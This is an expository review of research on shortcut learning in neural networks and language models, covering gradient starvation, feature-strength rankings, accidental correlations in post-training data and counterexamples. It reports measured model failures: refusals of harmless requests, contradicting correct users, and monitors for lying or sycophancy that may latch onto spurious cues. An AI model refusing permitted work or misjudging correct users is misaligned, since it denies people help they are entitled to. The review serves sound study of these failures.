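$$\Delta u_1 = -16\,\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_1}, \qquad \Delta u_2 = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_2}.$$

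Amplitude therefore affects only how fast each contribution changes. When the features are redundant, the training loss depends only on the sum $u_1+u_2$. A contribution of 17 from either feature alone gives the same loss as any mixture that adds up to 17, and the speeds determine which mixture training reaches.

In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is sometimes wrong and the classes overlap, so no linear boundary separates them. The logistic loss, the standard loss for two-class problems, then has a single lowest point, and the amplitudes don't affect where it lies. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 and a correlation of 0.6, the best linear model gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, measured by $u$. This is true whether the amplitude ratio is 1 or 64. The model learns the larger feature faster, but with enough training it also learns the smaller one.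 At a ratio of 64 the learning speeds differ by a factor of 4,096, so stopping early could still leave some bias.

The paper's theorem that linear networks are unbiased is weaker support than it seems. Hermann and colleagues approximate a very wide two-layer network by its neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that determines how the network learns. For a linear network with equally predictive features, their formula for the learned score again gives contributions in the ratio $a_1^2:a_2^2$. They measure bias by how the output changes when the amplitudes change, after rescaling the output to a standard size. In a linear network, changing the amplitudes only multiplies the whole output by a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the measured bias would be zero however unequal the contributions were.

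For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the same measure does find a bias. Its direction depends on

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplitude and mean. By this rule, a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 outweighs a core feature of 0.90 once its amplitude is about 1.24 times as large. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, and the proof assumes very little noise and approximates the kernel by a polynomial. It therefore gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size.

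The experimental evidence is clearer for nonlinearity and depth. Networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units had a bias on data where linear networks had little. When trained on the same data, deeper networks had a larger bias than shallower ones.

### Gradient starvation

In a nonlinear network, learning one feature faster early in training can also stop the network from learning the other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to the cross-entropy loss used in most classifiers. For two classes, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the example's influence on the next training step is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$.

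At the start, every example has a margin near zero and an influence of about 0.5. The strong feature grows fastest and raises the margins. The influence drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. The weak feature needs the influence of these same examples to grow, so it stays small even though it predicts the label perfectly well.

When the margin of the two-feature linear model reaches 5.1, the larger feature contributes 4.8 and the smaller one 0.3. Each example's influence is then about 0.006, roughly an eightieth of its starting value. If the smaller feature were the only one, it would contribute the whole 5.1.

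Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network separated them with a nearly straight line through the gap and ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

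Their formal definition compares fully trained networks. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one in a very wide network that behaves linearly in its weights, provided that the two have a small overlap in the same training examples. The overlap is essential. If each example contained only one of the features, learning one would not reduce the gradient for the other.

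The proposed remedy for starvation, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. The network then can't become very confident from one feature, so examples with that feature keep some influence on training. In the experiment with the curved groups, this restored the curved boundary. But if the dominant feature remains reliable on new data, starvation can prevent overfitting by making the network ignore weaker features.

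### A theorem about a shortcut and XOR

The starvation proof approximates the network as linear in its weights, which means its internal features barely change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for a two-layer ReLU network without this approximation.

Each input in the task is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, which are the conflict cases. All the other numbers are random. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples at each step.

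Learning goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the output weight of each neuron and its weight on $x_3$ come to have the same sign. From then on, each makes the other grow.
2. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights for XOR also multiply at a steady rate, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. For $d=10{,}000$ that is a hundredfold disadvantage. By the end of this phase, the network answers almost entirely by $x_3$.
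3. The margins on ordinary examples become large, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The same large margins reduce the growth of the XOR weights exponentially, and the network stays with the shortcut.

According to the theorem, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This holds for about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, but the theorem does not cover indefinite training.

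LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that counterexamples become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. Because the batches have to grow faster than $d$, the network can still see more and more counterexamples if $\lambda$ falls slowly enough, yet it gets nearly all such cases wrong. The proof needs $\lambda$ to be this small only for the third phase, and the shortcut's early lead also appears when $\lambda$ is constant.

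The outcome seems to differ for constant $\lambda$, although the only evidence is simulations and a simplified calculation. The shortcut's weight grows until the network's confidence in it matches its true reliability. If the weight overshoots that point, the counterexamples push it back down, the margins shrink and XOR can develop. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, several of the ten neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The others kept the shortcut, but the network could eventually classify both kinds of example correctly.

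The simplified calculation follows a single neuron. Let $\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is the log-odds that the shortcut is right, and let $q$ be the starting size of the XOR weight. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight overtakes it after a time of about

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/q)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},$$

where one unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps. For $q=0.01$ this gives:

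| Share of counterexamples, $\lambda$ | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

Reducing counterexamples from one in ten examples to one in a thousand multiplies the waiting time by about 30. The exact values mean little for a real network, but the trend shows how a network can have enough information to reject a shortcut and still follow it when training ends.

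More training does not always weaken a preference for simple features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks with very small starting weights. Early in training, the neurons that matter gather around a few directions determined by the data. Adding neurons does not add directions, so a wide network behaves like a much smaller one. They show that this concentration increases later in training on data with an XOR-like pattern, under an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges.

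Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may therefore transfer better to new tasks, and their experiments with joined digits and photographs support this. The simulations with constant $\lambda$ need not conflict with this suggestion, because they include counterexamples that keep pushing the network away from the shortcut, whereas redundant data contains none.

### How far "the simplest feature wins" holds

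A feature can also gain influence by being common, which limits the rule. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, February 2026) analyses a linear network trained on clustered data. Most examples belong to clusters with the shortcut, and a few belong to clusters without it. The network learns the direction of a large cluster faster than that of a small one, and the large cluster keeps more influence after training.

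Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in cluster $k$, $\|\mu_k\|$ the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ the spread within each cluster. Under squared-error loss, Lim and colleagues' formula for the final weight implies that the feature's contribution at the centre of its own cluster has the size

$$\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

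Here are the values for two clusters that each hold 45% of the examples and two that each hold 5%, all with centres at distance 2:

| Spread within clusters, $\sigma^2$ | Contribution, common cluster | Contribution, rare cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

All four features are equally simple and have the same amplitude, but the common ones have almost four times the influence of the others when the clusters are spread out. This advantage nearly disappears when the clusters are tight.

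This also limits how much gradient starvation can explain. Networks trained with squared-error loss still prefer common features, even though that loss does not reward ever-larger margins. Lim and colleagues show that a very strong spectral-decoupling penalty makes a cross-entropy model behave like one trained with squared error. The penalty can therefore remove the effect of large margins without removing the effect of frequency.

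Their results also show that a larger amplitude makes a feature faster to learn but, beyond a certain point, lowers its final weight. The feature's contribution in the formula above is its weight multiplied by its amplitude, so it still rises with amplitude, but it levels off at 1. The speed at which a network learns a feature therefore only imperfectly predicts the feature's influence after training.

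Lim and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18 trained to classify birds and faces. The shortcut labels fitted the network's fastest-learning directions better than the true labels did. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so the experiment describes a known preference and does not predict one.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, could also matter. Plain gradient descent produced the 16:1 ratio. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradients. In the two-feature model, this cancels the factor of 4 in the updates, so both weights grow equally and the features' contributions have a ratio of 4:1. The larger feature still determines the output in every conflict case, but by a smaller margin. This calculation requires each feature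 to have its own weight, which is rarely true in a real network.

In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (October 2026), Zhang and Liu compared Adam to SGD with momentum, which averages successive gradients, and to Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at once. They trained networks with one hidden layer on several tasks. In one, the correct answer was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single strong shortcut agreed with it 90% of the time in training. In another, the answer was the product of two signals, an XOR-like rule, and the shortcut agreed with it about 65% of the time. The shortcut was uninformative at test time in both tasks.

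| | Majority of 17 signals | Product of two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on conflict cases, SGD with momentum | 36% | 82% |
| Accuracy on conflict cases, Adam | 38% | 72% |
| Accuracy on conflict cases, Muon | 25% | 83% |
| Muon's answers changed by reversing the shortcut | 74% | 7% |

Networks trained with Muon relied on the shortcut most in the majority task but were the most accurate on conflict cases in the product task, so the ranking of optimisers depended on the task. The results also don't fit the rule that networks prefer the simplest feature. The product rule is more complex than its shortcut, but networks trained with all three optimisers mostly learned it. In the majority task, each of the 17 signals was as simple as the shortcut, and the networks reached about 80% accuracy when Zhang and Liu removed the shortcut from training. Networks trained with the shortcut still usually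 followed it on conflict cases.

The shortcut's predictivity probably explains part of this. A shortcut that is wrong 35% of the time supplies many counterexamples, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a large $\lambda$. The two tasks also differed in signal strength and the amount of irrelevant input, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Each result is an average over only three seeds.

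Zhang and Liu found that irrelevant inputs can matter more than the choice of optimiser. In a task with no shortcut but thousands of irrelevant inputs, all 20 optimiser settings they tried scored about 50%, which is chance, on the hardest group of examples. When they froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, accuracy on that group rose to 68–71% for the three main optimisers. Removing the irrelevant inputs only at test time had almost no effect, so the damage happened during training.

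Freezing the weights on background noise also removed Muon's advantage over other optimisers in the product task, although the rule and the frequency of the examples stayed the same. Without freezing, Muon scored 68% on the rarest type of example, while SGD with momentum and Adam both scored 56%. With freezing, Muon scored 84%, SGD with momentum 85% and Adam 89%.

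## Which features pretrained language models prefer

In a network trained from scratch, researchers can make one feature larger or more common than another and see which one the network learns. A pretrained language model already represents language, tone, grammar and other features in ways that nobody chose, so researchers have to measure its preferences. The broadest measurement so far comes from the forum post that paired 37 text features and tested classifiers on examples where the two features in a pair pointed to different labels.

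### A strength score for each feature

Some of the 37 features concern what a passage does, such as giving harmful advice or making false claims. Others concern style, including language, hedging and formality. The rest are mechanical, such as the planted word "walnut", a random string of characters, or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("l34rn1ng"). Matching each of the 663 usable pairs of features in both directions gives 1,326 contests.

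The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and compared three kinds of classifier:

- a fine-tuned copy of the model, which reads a passage and answers X or Y
- a probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the whole passage
- a probe on the activations at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt, where the model is about to answer

The result of a contest is a margin, the mean log-odds over the two conflict cells. Let $D_{AB}$ be the margin by which a classifier follows feature $A$ over feature $B$. The main finding is that one number per feature, its strength $s$, predicts these margins well:

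$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of their game. The fitted strengths are the numbers that minimise the total squared error:

$$\sum_{A,B}\bigl(D_{AB}-(s_A-s_B)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose language has a strength of 9, content 4 and hedging 1 (invented numbers). Language should then beat content by 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1 for the answer that language predicts. It should beat hedging by 8 nats, and content should beat hedging by 3. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change these predictions.

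The score was tested by refitting the strengths with one pair left out and predicting that pair's winner. This gave the right winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, where guessing would give 50%. The preferences were also almost perfectly transitive. When $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ also beat $C$ 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Simpler explanations did much worse. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, topic and paragraph layout 50%, and differences in vocabulary about 67%.

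But a held-out pair is an easier test than a held-out feature, because both features in the pair still appear in about 35 other pairs, which is plenty of data for estimating their strengths. The result shows that strengths combine predictably, but not that anyone could predict the strength of a feature that has never been paired with another.

### Which features rank high and low

Leetspeak and the language of the text were among the strongest features. Both affect a whole passage, which may be why the developer's classifier would learn to tell Spanish from English and ignore the code. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

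The low rank of these four features matters because developers want classifiers that detect such behaviour. Suppose a developer collects sycophantic replies to train a monitor, and all of them come from conversations with users who wanted validation. "The reply is sycophantic" and "the user wants validation" then fit the labels equally well. If sycophancy is the weaker feature, the monitor will learn to detect users who want validation and will miss sycophantic replies to everyone else.

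A small model may be bad at recognising a lie. When the author repeated the safety-related contests with a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety features gained strength under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a lot and the others less, but most still ranked low.

The ranking was mostly the same in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, Qwen3-1.7B's ranking was compared with those of two larger Qwen models, a Llama model and an OLMo model. The rank correlations (1 means the same order) were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. Contests using a bare prompt and a chat format had the same winner in 91 of 100 pairs.

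In further experiments, models learned to behave differently on the two kinds of passage instead of classifying them, for example by writing cheerfully after one and gloomily after the other. When the two features differed clearly in strength, the behaviour followed the classifier's preferred feature about 90% of the time. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, gave almost the same figure. A classifier's preference may therefore be an easy way to predict what a model would learn from the same data in other kinds of training. The ranking was less reliable with six competing features instead of two.

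### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

For a probe, a feature's strength is roughly how far the feature moves the model's activations. To see why, suppose the average activation of a passage is $m+u$ if it is in Spanish and $m-u$ if it is in English, and that code adds $v$ while prose subtracts it, where $m$, $u$ and $v$ are vectors.

1. Spanish code then lies at $m+u+v$ and English prose at $m-u-v$.
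2. A simple probe scores a passage by its position along the line between these two points, which has the direction $u+v$.
3. Spanish prose lies at $m+u-v$. Measured from the midpoint $m$, its score is

$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = \|u\|^2-\|v\|^2.$$

The products of $u$ with $v$ cancel, so the probe classifies by whichever feature moves the activations further, and the margin is the difference between the two features' strengths. If language moves the activations by 3 and content by 2, the score is $9-4=5$ in favour of language. Strength depends on squared size, as it does in linear networks trained from scratch. Real features don't add up exactly like this, but the planted strings, capital letters and leetspeak all had about the strength that their activation differences implied.

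Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely. The rank correlation between the strengths from probes and from fine-tuning was only 0.63, and the largest disagreements involved planted marks and safety features. A single planted word hardly changes an average over a whole passage, so a probe gives it little weight, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that word. The post offers this explanation as an unconfirmed intuition. Measurements at the last token support it, because attention has by then brought together information from the whole passage. Activation differences at that position had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage.

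Feature preferences also varied by layer. The preference for language was strong in the first layers, fell sharply in the middle, and was strongest in the last layers. The preference for whether a passage argues for a position showed the opposite pattern. The safety features ranked near the bottom in almost every layer, although harmfulness and refusal varied more in the middle layers.

### Where the ranking fails

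The strength score implies that reversing a pair should not change the winner. With fine-tuning, reversal sometimes changed it, as it did for mood and confidence, sycophancy and hedging, and sycophancy and remarks in brackets. The two features in these pairs usually had correlated activation differences, but many other correlated pairs kept the same winner, and the author found no rule that separated the two groups. Reversal hardly ever changed the winner with probes, as the calculation above predicts, because it changes the probe's direction to $u-v$ but leaves the margin at $\|u\|^2-\|v\|^2$.

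Near-ties are the other weak spot, since many fine-tuned copies then collapse to a single answer and retraining can change the winner.

A losing feature might only need to be more obvious in the text. The author tested this by intensifying the losing feature in passages for 33 of the features, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie:

| | Fine-tuning | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the intensified feature | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |
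| Typical size of a clear win | 10 to 30 nats | 5 to 20 nats |
| Effect on winners | 58% of near-ties changed | 1 of 663 contests changed |

In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the training data consisted of emotional lies and flatly written truths. The classifier was then given a conflict passage, written in a flat tone, about underground clockwork engines that cause the tides. Every sentence in the passage was false, but the classifier favored the answer for "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. The probe results suggest that a lie can become far more obvious to a human reader without producing a much larger signal in the averaged activations.

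These results come from a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, and nobody reviewed the code for its largely AI-run experiments in detail. The author worries most about the generated passages. A language model checked all of them, but the author looked at only some. Agreement across models makes the overall ranking more believable, but it would not expose a flaw in the passages if every model learned from the same ones. The exact position of any single feature is less reliable than the overall ranking.

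### Accidental correlations in post-training data

The correlations in these contests were deliberate, but real training data contains accidental ones, especially in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers build the data for this stage from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a dataset shows a behaviour without making clear when it is appropriate.

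One clear example is Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 and released with its training data. About 250 of the training prompts ask when someone invented something he didn't invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the model learns to answer that he didn't. Two features explain this answer equally well in these examples: the claim is false, and the question has the form "When did X invent Y?" The features conflict when a question in this form contains a true claim. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 can answer that he didn't.

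Murray and colleagues used two tools to find such cases and trace them to the data. The first, SURF, searches for prompts that cause a chosen kind of mistake:

1. It draws up to five descriptions of a prompt from a large collection, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all.
2. The model under test answers, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the mistake.
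3. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and draws their descriptions more often in the next round, which usually has 360 new prompts.

The second tool, TURF, starts from a bad answer. It picks out what is wrong with the answer, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data, and counts how many of the corresponding prompts share each description. For unwanted code in Tülu 3's answers, 831 of the 1,000 matches had a prompt with highly formal vocabulary. As defined in the paper, this count doesn't correct for how common a description is in the whole dataset, so a high count can only suggest a cause.

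The two tools and some keyword searches turned up several other correlations:

| In the training data | In Tülu 3's answers |
|---|---|
| "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Code in reply to formally worded requests that don't call for it |
| In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a typesetting language (0.07% in the other maths datasets), and 65% of answers use the software package sympy | Invented sympy output, since the model can't run the package. Adding LaTeX to questions raised sympy use by 50% and lowered accuracy |
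| 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it | Occasional claims that Ai2 made other companies' models |
| 93% of answers to maths problems in two numbered parts include "I hope it is correct" | The same phrase after new two-part problems |

To test for cause and effect, Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data. Removing the false invention questions or adding true claims with correct answers made the models reject fewer true claims. Leaving out the larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back lowered the rejection rate further, so datasets can reinforce one another. In a similar experiment, models trained without the phrase "I hope it is correct" never used it.

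The Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were all fine-tuned on the same examples, and all three learned the correlations that the researchers measured. The smallest model learned them most consistently. The later stages of training, DPO and reinforcement learning, strengthened some of these learned correlations and weakened others but didn't remove them.

SURF also found mistakes in commercial models from late 2025. The percentages below give the share of the 75 prompts from each search that produced a clear mistake:

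| Model | Unneeded code | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

The search was looking for prompts that cause mistakes, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. A figure of 100% means that the search succeeded completely, but it is little guide to how often users would see a refusal. When the researchers rephrased the worst prompts and sampled new answers, the failure rate for most kinds of mistake was still in the tens of per cent, so the mistakes were not just flukes of wording. The failure rate fell a great deal when the researchers gave the Claude models the long system prompts that Anthropic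 uses in its own products.

Haiku 4.5 sometimes rejects correct sums. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it answered "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It said no in all 20 attempts at "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none of the 20 at "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The model evidently has the right sum, so something about the question must trigger the contradiction. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording, and Tülu 3 is the only model whose mistakes they traced to training data.

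### Grammar as a clue to subject area

Models can also use grammar in place of meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern (its sequence of parts of speech) with a subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements linking two things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each kind of link had its own grammatical pattern.

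The models completed 92–94% of the statements correctly in the pattern they had learned for that kind of link. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell to 40–51%. Within the original pattern, replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy (90–93%), but using random words of the right grammatical type lowered it to 13–24%. Grammar alone was therefore not enough, but whether a sentence affirmed or denied the link had little effect.

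Relying on the grammatical pattern may not have been a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, like "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that the words would not reveal the subject area. That left the pattern as the main clue to which fact about X was required. A model that relied on this clue was using the best information it had, so it could be expected to do worse when the pattern pointed to the wrong kind of fact.

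They also tested for the effect in FlanV2, a collection of instruction data that developers use. FlanV2 puts the examples for each task into a fixed set of templates. For each example, the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with the familiar templates and 48% with the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

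Some of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the templates. A model that gets an example wrong with one template will probably get it wrong again when a few words change, whatever caused the error. A model that relied on grammar should keep scoring well in familiar templates after the words stop making sense, but OLMo-2-7B scored only 46% with opposites and 15% with random words. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o speculative because they couldn't confirm that it had trained on FlanV2. The retraining experiments with Tülu 3 are much better evidence that accidental correlations change a model's behaviour.

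### Forecasting the preference before training

Developers would like to know what a model will learn from a dataset before they train on it. For two known features, the activation differences at the last token give a fair idea of which one fine-tuning will favour. But measuring them requires passages with all four combinations of the two features, and a developer who has those can often just add them to the training data. Three papers from 2026 try to predict what a model will learn without requiring the developer to name the competing features first.

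The method in *From Data to Behavior*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), imitates the effect of training without changing any weights. It runs the training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token of each, which gives a vector $h^{(l)}$ for every layer $l$. It then adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations $a^{(l)}$ while the model answers test questions:

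$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

The datasets in the main test looked harmless but shifted a model's favourite animal, place or leader. Wang and colleagues compared the method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o's judgement of the data, both of which gave a forecast of 0% in every case. A random vector gave at most 1.7%. Here are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Target | Named as favourite before training | Forecast | After training |
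|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecast had the right direction in three cases and missed completely on New York. On these numbers, the method is barely better than assuming no change. Its average error across the four targets is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for assuming no change. In four similar tests of how often the model gave unsafe answers, the average errors were 4.0 and 4.2 points, respectively. Wang and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing the outcome. The method takes roughly 10–27% of the computing time of fine-tuning.

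Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, had more success with a different question: if developers train a model to follow one value, such as honesty, which other values will it follow more or less often? They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. Each model then faced dilemmas in which two values called for different actions. If the share of choices in line with a value rises from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is

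$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a},$$

the part of the remaining gap that training closed. A rise from 40% to 70% gives 0.5. If the share falls, the researchers divide by $a$ instead, so that a fall to zero gives −1.

The forecast uses the similarity between two values to predict how training on one affects the other. The baseline compared the values' written descriptions, and its rank correlation with the real effects was only 0.05. The better methods had the untrained model process responses that follow a value and responses that go against it, then compared the resulting activations or the changes that training on those responses would make. These methods reached 0.45. No forecast based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

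A correlation of 0.45 is modest, and it reflects only the order of the effects, not their size. But the forecast didn't use any results from the models it was forecasting, which makes it the most convincing of the three as a prediction made before training. The similarities between values were also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, much as the strength ranking carried over between models.

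*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel et al., 2026) reports the most accurate forecasts, for five models fine-tuned on bad answers within one subject. For example, unsafe answers to medical questions fit both "give unsafe medical advice" and "give unsafe advice". Questions about cooking or home repairs are conflict cases, because only the second rule requires an unsafe answer.

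If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of bad answers in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another subject, the two were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the invented values $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 54% of questions in the other subject.

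Each pair of subjects has its own line, but for a given pair, different models mostly lie near the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the lines on four models and predicting the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophantic ones, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than using the average rate. One exception was the slope $\beta$ from extreme sports to medicine, which was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. The sycophancy result is less impressive because sycophancy spread so easily that its rate in a new subject was usually close to its rate in the training subject.

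This method needs $p_{\text{in}}$, which a developer can measure only after training. It also needs earlier models trained on the same subject and tested on the other subject. She can use it to skip some testing, but not to decide whether to train on the data.

The lines also show which training choices affect how far a behaviour spreads. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much the weights can change, mostly moved models along the same line, so they gave fewer unsafe answers in other subjects only because they had learned less in the training subject. Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope for unsafe answers than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy.

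## Adding examples that separate the features

The most direct way to change what a model learns is to add conflict cases with correct labels to the training data, as counterexamples to the shortcut. Unlike an explanation, counterexamples lower the shortcut's training score, which makes them a good standard for judging explanations. An explanation's effect can be measured as the number of counterexamples needed to change the model's answers by the same amount.

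### What a counterexample does to training

Suppose the model sorts by language and favours the answer that language predicts by 5 nats. Under the logistic loss, with the log-odds of the correct label as the margin, an ordinary passage and a counterexample then have very different effects:

| Training passage | Margin | Loss | Influence on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code, label X | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
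| Spanish prose, label Y | −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 |

The counterexample has about 148 times as much influence as the ordinary passage. It weakens the model's connection between Spanish and X and strengthens its connection between prose and Y. A large model could also lower the loss by memorising the passage, so the developer still needs to test on conflict cases she kept out of training.

If a share $\lambda$ of the passages are counterexamples, divided equally between the two conflict cells, a model that uses only language can't bring its average loss below

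$$-\lambda\ln\lambda-(1-\lambda)\ln(1-\lambda).$$

The lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring content is 0.325 when 10% of passages are counterexamples and 0.056 when 1% are. A model that uses content can approach zero in both cases, so the intended feature now gives a lower loss, but only slightly lower when counterexamples are rare.

Counterexamples don't prevent the model from learning the shortcut first. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a shortcut's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its correlation with the label. Making 1% of passages counterexamples lowers that correlation only from 1 to 0.98. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a toy problem in which the shortcut was wrong in a share $\nu$ of the examples and another feature allowed perfect accuracy. Models tended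 to get stuck at $1-\nu$, the accuracy of the shortcut alone, and they stayed there longer when $\nu$ was smaller.

### How many are enough

The forum experiments with 37 text features also included counterexamples from both conflict cells, labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the data. A developer who doubles her Spanish code and English prose may therefore not need to double her counterexamples, the Spanish prose and English code.

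This can be reconciled with the theory, in which rarer counterexamples made a network take longer to drop the shortcut, by counting counterexamples instead of training steps. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified calculation, multiplying the time taken to drop the shortcut by the share of counterexamples gives 1.3 for a share of 10% and 0.4 for a share of 0.1%. These products are proportional to the number of counterexamples the network processed in that time, so the number needed changed only by a factor of about three when the share fell by a factor of 100. Each pass through a larger dataset also takes more steps, so the same counterexamples can have about the same total effect per pass.

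The experiments also tested whether a model trained on one conflict cell gives the intended answer in the other. The developer, for example, would train on Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, then test on English code, where the rules "code" and "both" still give different answers. Across the 663 pairs of features, adding the third cell moved nearly every model towards the intended feature, usually by 10 to 20 nats. The model then gave the intended answer in the unseen fourth cell in 69% of cases.

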